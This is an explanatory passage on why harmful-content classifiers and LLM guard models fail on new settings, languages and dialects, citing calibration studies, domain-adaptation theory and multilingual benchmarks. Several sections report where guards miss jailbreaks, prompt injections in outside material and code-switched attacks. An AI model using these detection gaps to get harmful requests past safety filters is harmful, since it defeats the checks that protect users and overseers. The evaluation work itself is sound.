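The misreading has a long history. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an influential test of toxic output from language models, noted that Jigsaw had calibrated Perspective by isotonic regression, which fits a never-falling curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. It concluded that a score could be read as a probability of toxicity, without considering which texts the curve was fitted to. A Jigsaw engineer quoted in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* also said that the scores "already represent probabilities". *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) still said that a score of 0.7 meant 7 out of 10 people would find the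 comment toxic. When Kumar and colleagues tested this, their participants agreed with Perspective only 45% of the time on comments it rated 90% likely to be toxic.

*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap on tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. Five annotators each labelled 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores. A tweet scoring about 0.7 had a 0.2 chance of being judged toxic by majority vote. A base rate of 10% would produce that figure on its own, as the table shows, but other things probably contributed. The annotators applied the definition very differently, with one marking 12 of the tweets as toxic and another 103.

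Vidgen and colleagues then fitted a new curve from scores to labels using 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual label, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of this improvement comes from no longer overstating the risk, since giving every tweet the sample's average chance of toxicity would probably also score around 0.1 or less. The AUC stayed at 0.899 because recalibration doesn't reorder the tweets.

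Recalibration can't fix a classifier that ranks texts poorly. Vidgen and colleagues also tested a well-known academic hate speech detector, which had an AUC of 0.745. After recalibration, its estimated probability of hate never rose above 0.4, so no score meant that a tweet was more likely than not to be hateful.

### A different mix of texts

An overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates for different kinds of text. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of ordinary harmless comments and 40% of harmless comments that contain swear words. In the developer's test set, 5% of the harmless comments contain swearing, so the false positive rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.9%. On a gaming forum where 30% of the harmless comments contain swearing, the same classifier has a false positive rate of 13.4% under the same definition of harm.

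In this case, the team can correct the estimate without new labels. It counts how many comments on the forum contain swearing, then weights the developer's labelled examples to match. In general, each old text x gets the weight w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x). This works only if the separate rates of 2% and 40% also hold on the new forum, and they may not if people there swear differently. The method also fails if the forum contains a kind of text that the test set lacks. For example, a team can't learn how a classifier handles software documentation by reweighting news comments, because there are no documentation examples to weight.

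A change in the mix of texts can also make calibrated scores inaccurate. A classifier might give a score of 0.8 to both crude jokes, which are rarely harmful, and plain threats, which nearly always are, because about 80% of the whole group is harmful. In a setting with more jokes and fewer threats, fewer than 80% of the texts scored 0.8 would be harmful.

### A different rule for harm

Return to the invented test set of 1,000 comments, in which the classifier flagged 80 of 100 harmful comments and 45 of 900 harmless ones. Suppose a second site wants to use the classifier but allows insults aimed at politicians, and 40 of the 80 correctly flagged comments are of this type. Under the second site's rule:

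| | Original rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| False positive rate | 45 of 900 (5%) | 85 of 940 (9%) |
| Precision | 80 of 125 (64%) | 40 of 125 (32%) |

The comments, scores and flags are identical in both columns, so the second site could not tell from them that precision had halved. To find out, it can reuse the old comments, but somebody has to label them again.

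In the extreme case, the rule a classifier was trained to apply barely overlaps with the rule the new setting needs. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 1B, one of Meta's guard models, on collections of jailbreaks and got an F1 of 0, which it calls "a taxonomy mismatch, not a model failure". Llama Guard's 14 categories of harm don't include prompt injection, and most of the jailbreaks told a model to ignore its instructions without asking for anything harmful. Under those categories, the classifier was right to pass them as safe.

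*When Benchmarks Lie* reports that the Llama Guard family of classifiers caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of injections hidden in outside material. Someone who read only the figure for harmful requests could easily deploy one of these classifiers as a general defense against attacks.

### What theory can promise

It would be convenient to have a guarantee that covered all these shifts at once. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known one. Let S be the old setting (the source), T the new one (the target), and h a classifier from some family, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is

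error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term is the classifier's error in the old setting, which the developer has already measured.

The term ½ d(S, T) measures how much the texts in the two settings differ in ways this family of classifiers can detect. It is the largest change between settings in how often any two classifiers in the family disagree. Checking whether two classifiers disagree doesn't require knowing which is right, so unlabelled texts are enough. In practice, researchers approximate ½ d(S, T) by training another classifier to predict which setting a text came from. If it gets a share e of a balanced sample wrong, ½ d(S, T) is roughly 1 − 2e. This estimate is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 1 when it tells the settings apart perfectly.

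The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family can achieve, counting its error in the old setting plus its error in the new one. If no classifier in the family could do well in both settings, λ is large, and we can't infer from a classifier's success in the old setting that it will succeed in the new one.

Nobody can calculate λ without labels from the new setting, because it includes an error rate there. If two forums have exactly the same comments, but one bans mockery of politicians and the other permits it, the first two terms of the bound are the same for both. Only λ can reflect the difference in their rules, and a team with only unlabelled comments can't calculate it. Ben-David and colleagues use spam filtering as an example, where it's reasonable to assume that users mostly agree on what counts as spam, but that assumption is much harder to defend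 for toxicity.

Even with a small λ, the bound is often too loose to be useful. If a classifier has 5% error in the old setting and the setting-guesser is wrong 30% of the time, the bound allows an error of up to 45% plus λ. The bound also applies to overall error, which is a poor measure when harm is rare. If 1% of inputs are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything misses all of them but has an error of only 1%.

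A better method can't generally make up for the missing labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example in which texts are evenly spaced points along a line. The odd-numbered points occur only in the old setting and are all harmless, while the even-numbered ones occur only in the new setting and are all harmful. No text occurs in both settings, so the assumption that the same text keeps the same label holds trivially. The points alternate so closely that a simple classifier can't tell the settings apart. Yet the best classifier for the old setting labels everything harmless and gets almost every text in the new setting wrong.

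Real comments resemble those points in that few long ones recur word for word, so it helps little to assume that identical texts keep the same labels. Transfer depends on the stronger assumption that similar texts get similar labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also proved that reweighting the old examples can help greatly in one task and do great damage in another, even though the available data look the same in both. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee from unlabelled text, but they don't show that transfer usually fails, and the same researchers say that adaptation clearly works in practice.

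### Classifiers that recognise the dataset

Sometimes a classifier fails on new texts because it learned to detect something other than harm. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, a detector fine-tuned for prompt injections had an F1 of 0.721 on one collection of jailbreaks and 0.004 on texts from a different source. Shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the label in its training data, may cause such drops.

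Prompt-attack datasets offer many shortcuts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity assembled 18 of them, with about 105,000 prompts. In one, Mosscap, every prompt is an attack that tries to make a chatbot reveal a password, and every prompt begins with the same instructions about keeping the password secret. A classifier could get all of Mosscap right by recognising those instructions and ignoring what the user wrote. Similarly, it could learn that anything resembling an email from the Enron collection is harmless.

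Fomin's classifiers were probes, which are simple models that read the internal activations of a language model as it processes a prompt. Researchers usually test probes with cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts together, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Each test part then contains prompts from the same datasets as the training parts, so shortcuts learned in training still work. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four language models, the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

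Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a more direct comparison:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy when the whole dataset is held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

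The average of these gaps isn't much help for planning, because the loss on a new dataset could be negligible or very large. The loss also depends on which language model the probe is built on. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a held-out set of injections in tool outputs, while a probe on the small Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using sparse features, which re-encode the activations to make them easier to interpret. This classifier is much like the setting-guesser in the Ben-David bound. When a classifier can tell datasets apart this well, the divergence between them is probably close to its maximum, and the bound guarantees almost nothing about the error rate in the new setting.

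Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap. After Fomin merged two closely related collections, 17 datasets remained, of which six contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts. In those eleven, a classifier can infer the label by recognising the dataset. But the gap still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets with a real mixture of both.

Held-out datasets that contain only attacks complicate the measurement, because they yield a recall but no false positive rate or AUC. The figure of 0.912 therefore pools scores from 17 classifiers, each trained on a different selection of data. Part of the drop may arise because some classifiers give consistently higher scores than others, even if each one ranks its own texts reasonably well.

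Shortcuts also haven't been proven to cause the gap. Fomin identified 14 sparse features whose weight in the classifier fell by at least half, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was missing. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets, did little better, and the best improved results by 0.7 points. Deleting the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset made results 1.75 points worse, whereas deleting random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks.

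Leave-one-dataset-out testing can overestimate a classifier's accuracy in a new setting if the training data still includes a dataset similar to the held-out one. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are both lists of harmful requests. Average accuracy on the two was 71.1% when Fomin held them out one at a time and 44.6% when he held out both together. The method can also underestimate accuracy if the held-out dataset differs more from the training data than anything the classifier will receive in use. And because the datasets are fixed, the method doesn't test what happens when attackers study the classifier and adapt to it.

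### Hate speech on an ordinary day

Hate speech researchers had run into these problems years earlier. In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete warned that the usual ways of validating detectors overstated how well they worked, and Wiegand and colleagues described biases in how researchers had collected the datasets. It became standard to train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. But the second dataset usually also came from keyword searches or other selective sampling, so the test couldn't measure how well the detector would work on ordinary traffic.

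For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples from all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

The detectors included Perspective, popular open models and two small general-purpose language models. The metric was average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of short test cases for known difficulties, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

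Much of that fall is probably due to the low base rate of hate in these tweets. Average precision depends on the base rate, and a random ordering of the tweets would score only about 0.7%. The classifier in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would have a precision of 11% at this base rate. A score of 9.4% means that most of what the detectors flag will be wrong, but it doesn't mean that they learned nothing or became nine times worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

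The mix of texts also differed. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it. In two thirds of the samples, attacks over politics were more common among the hateful tweets than in the academic datasets, and detectors missed these attacks disproportionately often.

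Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled the targets on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. These results fit the idea that a relevant test set is more useful than a large one, but they rest on only 12 samples. The base rate also varied across the samples, from 0.2% to 1.7%, which affects average precision by itself.

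Perspective did better than the open hate speech detectors in most languages, even though its developers built it to detect toxicity. Tonneau and colleagues used its "identity attack" score, the closest match to their definition of hate speech. They think Perspective did well because Jigsaw had optimised it for unfamiliar real-world text. A tool's stated purpose is therefore an imperfect guide to which tool will work best.

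The samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, so the figures for individual places are uncertain. The samples also come from one platform on one day, and the language models tested are now old. Larger current models may well do better, but the base rate would be just as low.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators using the best public detectors would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English, that came to 5.1 million tweets a day. If moderators reviewed only the top-scoring 1%, they would catch between 20% and 40% of the hateful tweets in most of the samples.

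## Use in other languages

Using a classifier in a new language can simultaneously change the base rate of harmful texts, the mix of texts and the definition of harm. The classifier may also extract less information from each text because its developer trained it mainly on English.

### What changes with the language

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually derive this vocabulary from mostly English text. A common English insult may therefore be a single token, while an equally common Yoruba insult may be split into several fragments that also occur in harmless words. A message also takes up more tokens in Yoruba than in English, so a classifier with a length limit may process only part of it.

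Training examples are scarce in many languages too. Chinese and English make up nearly half of Qwen3Guard's training data. To fill some of the gap, the Qwen Team used its own translation system to translate existing examples into 15 more languages.

Test sets are often translations as well. The Qwen Team used its translation system to make Chinese versions of several English test sets. Machine translation tends to produce standard prose without the misspellings, slang and wordplay of real abuse, so a classifier can do well on a translated test set and still miss the abuse people actually write. A translated set also contains only the harms that the writers of the English original thought of.

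Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-mixing or code-switching. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on MultiJail, where each harmful request is in a single language, and on CSRT, a set of 315 code-switched attacks. The largest Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 0.77 on MultiJail to 0.56 on CSRT, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard's fell from 0.80 to 0.63. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, scored 0.78 on MultiJail and 0.81 on CSRT, so code-switching doesn't lower every classifier's score. The two sets may differ in other ways, and attacks designed to confuse a model are probably a poor guide to how well it classifies ordinary bilingual conversation.

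Some harms have no close English counterpart, or count as harms only under one country's rules. The Qwen Team built a test of Chinese prompts on politically sensitive topics. Its rule on these topics forbids deliberately spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. WildGuard, an open guard model built for English, had an F1 of 17.8 on this test and 82.0 on a Chinese translation of its own English test set. Both tests are in Chinese, so the language can't explain most of that gap. A company outside China might not want the political rule, and then WildGuard's low score on that test wouldn't matter to it.

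### German on Perspective

Even when a classifier officially supports a language, its scores in that language may not be comparable with its English scores. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective gave German texts much higher toxicity scores than texts in other languages, although it supported German at the time.

Nogara and colleagues began with about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 for tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 for the rest. German speakers might be ruder on Twitter, so to compare scores for the same content, the researchers used the program Argos Translate to translate 1.2 million German tweets about Covid vaccines into English. The median score was 0.132 for the original tweets and 0.012 for the translations.

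Machine translation can soften a text by dropping swear words, which would also lower the English scores. To test this, the team compared 10,000 German tweets and 10,000 Italian tweets with their English translations. The German tweets typically scored 0.085 higher than their translations, while the Italian tweets scored about the same. The team then translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. This is probably the most convincing check, because both versions came from the same tweets and the same translation program.

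Other checks addressed the subject matter and the alphabet:

- Summaries of about 12,000 Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English. Encyclopedia entries contain little abuse, so neither angry users nor the subject of vaccines can explain the difference.
- German tweets with at least one special character, such as ä or ü, had a median of 0.08, and those without any had a median of 0.07. Swedish also uses such letters, but tweets from Sweden didn't show the same odd pattern of scores.
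- Two simple classifiers tried to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the unusually common German scores. They did no better than chance.

In most languages almost every tweet received its own score, but in the German-speaking countries ten values, each recurring identically to eight decimal places, accounted for more than 10% of all scores. This suggests a fault in the model, although nobody outside Google could inspect it to find the cause.

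At the threshold of 0.7 that Perspective's documentation recommended, a site would remove about ten times more of the German tweets than of the same tweets in English. Across all thresholds, the median increase was 430% for tweets and 410% for users. An increase of 430% means more than five times as many, though Nogara and colleagues summarise the result as "four times more".

The same score doesn't mean the same thing in German and English, so measurement invariance doesn't hold. But the study had no human labels, so it can't show how many of the extra German removals would be mistakes, or whether the English scores were too low. It covered only Perspective's main toxicity score, as returned in 2022 and 2023. The team also reports a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the gap between that score and the English translation's, and concludes that the bias is worst for the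 most toxic tweets. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, because when nearly all the English scores are close to zero, the gap nearly equals the German score.

A separate German threshold would help a site that wants to remove a similar share of comments in each language. It couldn't separate the many tweets that share the same score, and the site would need labeled German comments to choose it properly. Perspective can also miss harmful German messages, despite its high scores. Nogara and colleagues cite Mihaljević and Steffen's study of antisemitism on Telegram, which found that well-known antisemitic codes could substantially lower a message's toxicity score.

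### English-centred and multilingual guards

RTP-LX is a multilingual collection of toxic and harmless prompts derived from RealToxicityPrompts. The Qwen Team used it to compare guard models in 40 languages. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Guard model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Average of 30 less widely tested languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 95.4 | 78.1 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
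| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 92.1 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 74.8 | 77.4 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 46.0 |

Someone who tested only in English would choose Nvidia's guard model, NeMoGuard, even though it has the lowest average in the last column. WildGuard's F1 is 56 points lower in those 30 languages than in English, while Qwen3Guard's is only 8 points lower in strict mode. Llama Guard 3's F1 drops even less, but only because it is also low in English.

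Qwen3Guard's advantage depends on the mode. In loose mode, which treats "controversial" texts as safe, its F1 drops by 31 points. The model apparently still detects toxic prompts in the other languages but labels many of them "controversial" instead of "unsafe", so its toxicity detection transfers much better than its severity grading. A company that chose loose mode after testing in English could get a far more permissive filter for its Arabic-speaking users.

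Published RTP-LX scores for WildGuard don't agree. The Qwen Team reports an average of 43.9, whereas Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, report 50.8. Differences in averaging explain only part of the gap. The Qwen Team weights its 40 languages equally, and doing the same with the second team's scores gives about 49. Scores for individual languages also differ. WildGuard's English score is 93.9 in the first report and 88.8 in the second, and its Arabic score is 17.3 in the first and 20.5 in the second. Neither report explains why. Zhao and colleagues describe RTP-LX as covering 28 languages, so the teams may have used different releases or converted its labels into "toxic" and "harmless" differently.

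Other guards' scores vary even more. PolyGuard averages 80.9 in the Qwen Team's table and 79.5 in Lin and colleagues', but 96 in Zhao and colleagues'. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), which presents a competing guard model, repeats the Qwen Team's row for WildGuard exactly. But it lists the largest Qwen3Guard at 84.9 in loose mode, a figure that cannot be derived from the Qwen Team's own loose-mode scores. A row copied from another report isn't a second measurement, and comparing guards within one team's table is safer than comparing them across tables.

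The broad pattern holds in both detailed sets of results. In Lin and colleagues' scores, WildGuard's F1 falls from 88.8 in English to 43.3 in the less widely tested languages, and Qwen3Guard's F1 in strict mode falls from 86.1 to 83.6.

The drop also depends on what the guard screens. For Arabic prompts, Lin and colleagues report an F1 of 20.5 for WildGuard on RTP-LX and 52.8 on PolyGuard's test set. For Arabic answers in RTP-LX, its F1 is 78.0, close to its English score of 82.2. F1 depends on the share of toxic texts in each set, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they vary too much for a single number to describe how well WildGuard works in Arabic.

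### Ten African languages

Most multilingual tests cover languages with large amounts of text online. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Zulu.

To create the material, 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote questions likely to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. For each English question the team used, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in the country the question came from. Other language models then wrote two conversations, one in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them. The safety classifier has to identify which conversation follows the rules and which breaks them.

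Abdullahi and colleagues translated the policies and conversations with Google Translate, and an automatic grader based on a GPT model scored each translation. Four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, read 20 translated policy-conversation pairs to find the score above which translations reliably kept the original meaning. They chose 70%, and the team applied this cut-off to every language. A pair stayed in the test only if both the policy and the conversation passed.

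The filter reduced 3,572 pairs in 11 languages to 2,307 in 10. It removed all the Tumbuka pairs, 290 of the 388 Igbo pairs, and 105 of the 144 Nyanja pairs. The remaining pairs are those a machine could translate well, so they may be easier for the guards than real conversations. Undetected translation errors, however, would make the guards look worse than they are.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. In the middle column, the conversation is in an African language but the policy is in English.

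| Model | Both in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
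| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

About half the conversations should break the rules, because each question produced one that does and one that doesn't. A guard that flagged everything would then score about 67. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scores 95.1 in English but does worse than this baseline when both texts are in the African language.

NeMoGuard's drop from 36.9 to 1.4 is harder to attribute to language alone. NeMoGuard and Qwen3Guard use fixed categories of harm that may not match the rules in a particular policy, so both already had a problem in English. DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard are prompted with the policy and score high in English, so their losses outside English are better evidence of the effect of language.

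DeepSeek 3.1, a general-purpose model not trained as a guard, performed best after translation. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training may have fitted the larger gpt-oss-safeguard too closely to English patterns. That could explain some of its drop, but its base model, gpt-oss-120b, also fell, from 94.2 to 64.6, so most of the loss seems to predate the safety training.

Results also varied between the African languages. When everything was translated, a selection of the models misclassified 24% of the Swahili texts, 32% of the Zulu texts and 44% of the Nyanja texts, though the Nyanja figure is based on only 39 pairs. None of the models had been trained on African-language policies and conversations of this kind, so a single result for "African languages" would be a poor guide to any one language.

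### Which language should the policy be in?

A company with Hausa-speaking users and an English rulebook could leave the rules in English or translate them. In the UbuntuGuard results, translating the rules lowered the F1 of 11 of the 15 models. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost almost 30 points and Llama 3.3 lost 11. DynaGuard gained nearly 8, which is surprising because its developers had evaluated it only in English.

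Qwen3Guard gained more than 11 points, but this is weak evidence that it applied the translated rules better, because it classifies texts by its own categories. The policy was part of its input, so changing the policy's language could have affected the output in other ways.

Another reason for caution is that Google Translate handled conversations much better than policies in several languages. For Igbo, the average quality score was 92.4 for conversations and 42.6 for policies. A small error may not matter in a conversation, but it can change what a rule forbids. Leaving the policy in English is a reasonable starting point for most of these models, though given the gain for DynaGuard, a team should try both versions on its own texts.

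### Rules from local law

Zhao and colleagues designed BabelSafe to avoid both translation and a single worldwide definition of harm. GPT-5 worked in the original languages to extract rules from 17 regulations, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. Language models then wrote requests and answers that break or follow those rules, again without translation. The benchmark has 13 language settings, including Turkish, Korean, Arabic and separate versions of French for France and Canada.

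Many of the rules concern conduct that older guard models were not meant to detect, such as running an AI system without the required human oversight. The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.61 on simple requests and 0.08 on requests that disguised the violation as routine professional business. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each text, scored 0.85 and 0.84. BabelGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model that the team trained on BabelSafe's training data, scored 0.97 and 0.90.

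These gaps may have little to do with language. Zhao and colleagues report scores by language only for BabelGuard, and on simple requests these all lie between 0.95 and 0.99. Chinese and English are the two largest languages in Qwen3Guard's training data, but the published scores don't show whether it did better in them. Qwen3Guard more likely scored low because the rules cover conduct outside its categories and, unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, it wasn't given the rules.

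Five language models labelled the texts in BabelSafe, and at least four had to agree on each label. Ten people checked each text in a sample from every language. Their individual judgements matched the labels 82% of the time overall and 73% of the time for chatbot answers. BabelSafe's labels for what counts as harmful locally are therefore open to dispute, especially in borderline cases.

### Translating first

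The simplest remedy is to translate every text into English and then run an English classifier. This needs no new training, and a team can keep its existing threshold. In the German study, translation removed most of the inflated scores. But without human labels, nobody can tell how many abusive tweets also scored below the threshold because translation softened them.

When a text is translated into English before being filtered, the translator's errors add to the filter's. Suppose an English filter catches 90% of harmful texts, but the translator preserves what makes a text harmful only 80% of the time. If the filter misses every text that loses its harmful meaning in translation, the two systems together catch 72%. The losses would probably be greatest for slang, coded slurs and mixed-language messages, which are common in abuse.

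Translating text before filtering it requires a usable translator. In UbuntuGuard, translated Tumbuka conversations scored 0.4% on average, compared with more than 92% in each of the ten other languages. An automatic grader produced these scores, and they measure translation out of English, whereas a filter needs translation into English. They still suggest that translating first could be practical for Swahili and hopeless for Tumbuka, even though both are Bantu languages of eastern Africa.

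A guard model can also translate the text itself as part of its reasoning. Lin and colleagues added training examples in which the guard first translates a text into a language with more training data and then reasons about it. They also compared versions of their model that gave the label first with versions that wrote an explanation first. After ordinary fine-tuning, explaining first lowered the F1 on multilingual prompts from 76.3 to 74.2. After further training with reinforcement learning, it raised the F1 from 76.5 to 79.3. The comparison does not isolate the effect of translation from the rest of the explanation, so it shows only that extra reasoning can help a guard that has learned to use it. Writing the explanation first also delays the decision, and the released model gives its label first.

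### Multilingual training

The RTP-LX results are the best evidence for training a guard in many languages, since PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard in strict mode keep most of their English performance in other languages. But a guard can still perform poorly in some of the languages it nominally supports, as Qwen3Guard's scores in the African languages show.

If most of a guard's non-English training examples are attacks, it can learn to treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of danger and flag harmless messages from people who write in it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages to prevent this. Anyone can test for the problem by running a guard on a few hundred ordinary messages in the new language. A benchmark made up only of harmful texts would not detect it, because a guard that flagged every message in that language would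 get a perfect score.

The Twitter results from Tonneau and colleagues suggested that more training data isn't enough if it covers the wrong harms. Translating another million English examples into Hausa would give a classifier more Hausa text, but that text wouldn't show whom people insult in northern Nigeria, or how.

### Local policies and local classifiers

A team can give a policy-prompted guard local rules without retraining it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training an early version of BabelGuard without a tenth of BabelSafe's rules or any of the examples based on them. On texts about the withheld rules, the guard's average F1 was 0.61 without the relevant rule in its prompt and 0.75 with it. The guard had already trained on other rules from the same sources, so a rulebook from a new legal system might help less. Local rules also don't fix a guard's poor processing of a language,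 as the policy-prompted guards in UbuntuGuard show.

A team can also build its own classifier from local texts and labels. Nogara and colleagues cite one that Wich and colleagues developed for abusive German messages on Telegram. Its F1 was 54.8%, compared with 53.5% for Perspective on the same task. The small difference suggests that Perspective could still identify abusive German messages about as well as a purpose-built tool, even though its German scores were on a different scale from its English ones. A site using Perspective on German comments might do nearly as well by labelling a few hundred of them and setting a new threshold as by building a new model.

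## Use on other groups of speakers

People who share a language differ in dialect, in slang and in which words they treat as insults. If most of a test set comes from one group, a classifier can have low error rates on that test set and still regularly misclassify what another group says.

### When "gay" becomes a warning sign

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave unreasonably high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the held-out test set, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%). Treating the word as evidence of toxicity would usually have worked on these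 pages, but it would fail badly on a forum where gay people talk about their lives.

To measure the effect, the team made 77,000 examples by inserting different identity terms into template sentences, half of them toxic. It then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, so that the worst-affected terms were no more common in toxic text than in harmless text of similar length. The variation in false positive rates between terms fell by 29%, while the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (from 0.960 to 0.959). Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the balance, not the extra data.

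This remedy requires someone to list the affected words in advance, and template sentences are much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) addresses the second problem by introducing a large test set of real comments labeled with the identities they mention.

### African American English

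Balancing training data for a dialect is harder than balancing it for a list of words. Many African Americans, but not all, use African American English, and so do some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used software to estimate the dialect of tweets in two popular training collections. Tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in one collection (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

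Classifiers trained on these collections reproduced the pattern on other tweets. The first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for "white-aligned" English. In a separate collection with self-reported race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a similar result by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, all of which predicted higher rates of abuse for African American English.

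The groups might really differ in how often they post offensive tweets, and comparing the share of tweets flagged can't rule this out. Sap and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other.

A test for differential item functioning doesn't need that assumption, because it compares tweets with the same human label. The published error rates for the first classifier make such a test possible:

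| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets without the label "offensive" that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Tweets labelled offensive or hateful that it called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |

In both rows, the classifier was more likely to flag tweets in African American English than other tweets with comparable labels. The odds of being flagged were about 9 times as high in the first row and 8 times as high in the second. A small share of the errors in the first row confuse two kinds of harm, because tweets labelled as hate speech also lack the label "offensive".

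Comparing overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Accuracy that high is possible with a 46.3% error rate on tweets not labeled "offensive" only if at least 88% of the African American English tweets had that label. The collection came from Twitter searches for terms in a hate speech database, which may have brought in many such tweets. The 46.3% was therefore calculated from at most 12% of the African American English tweets.

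### Who wrote the labels

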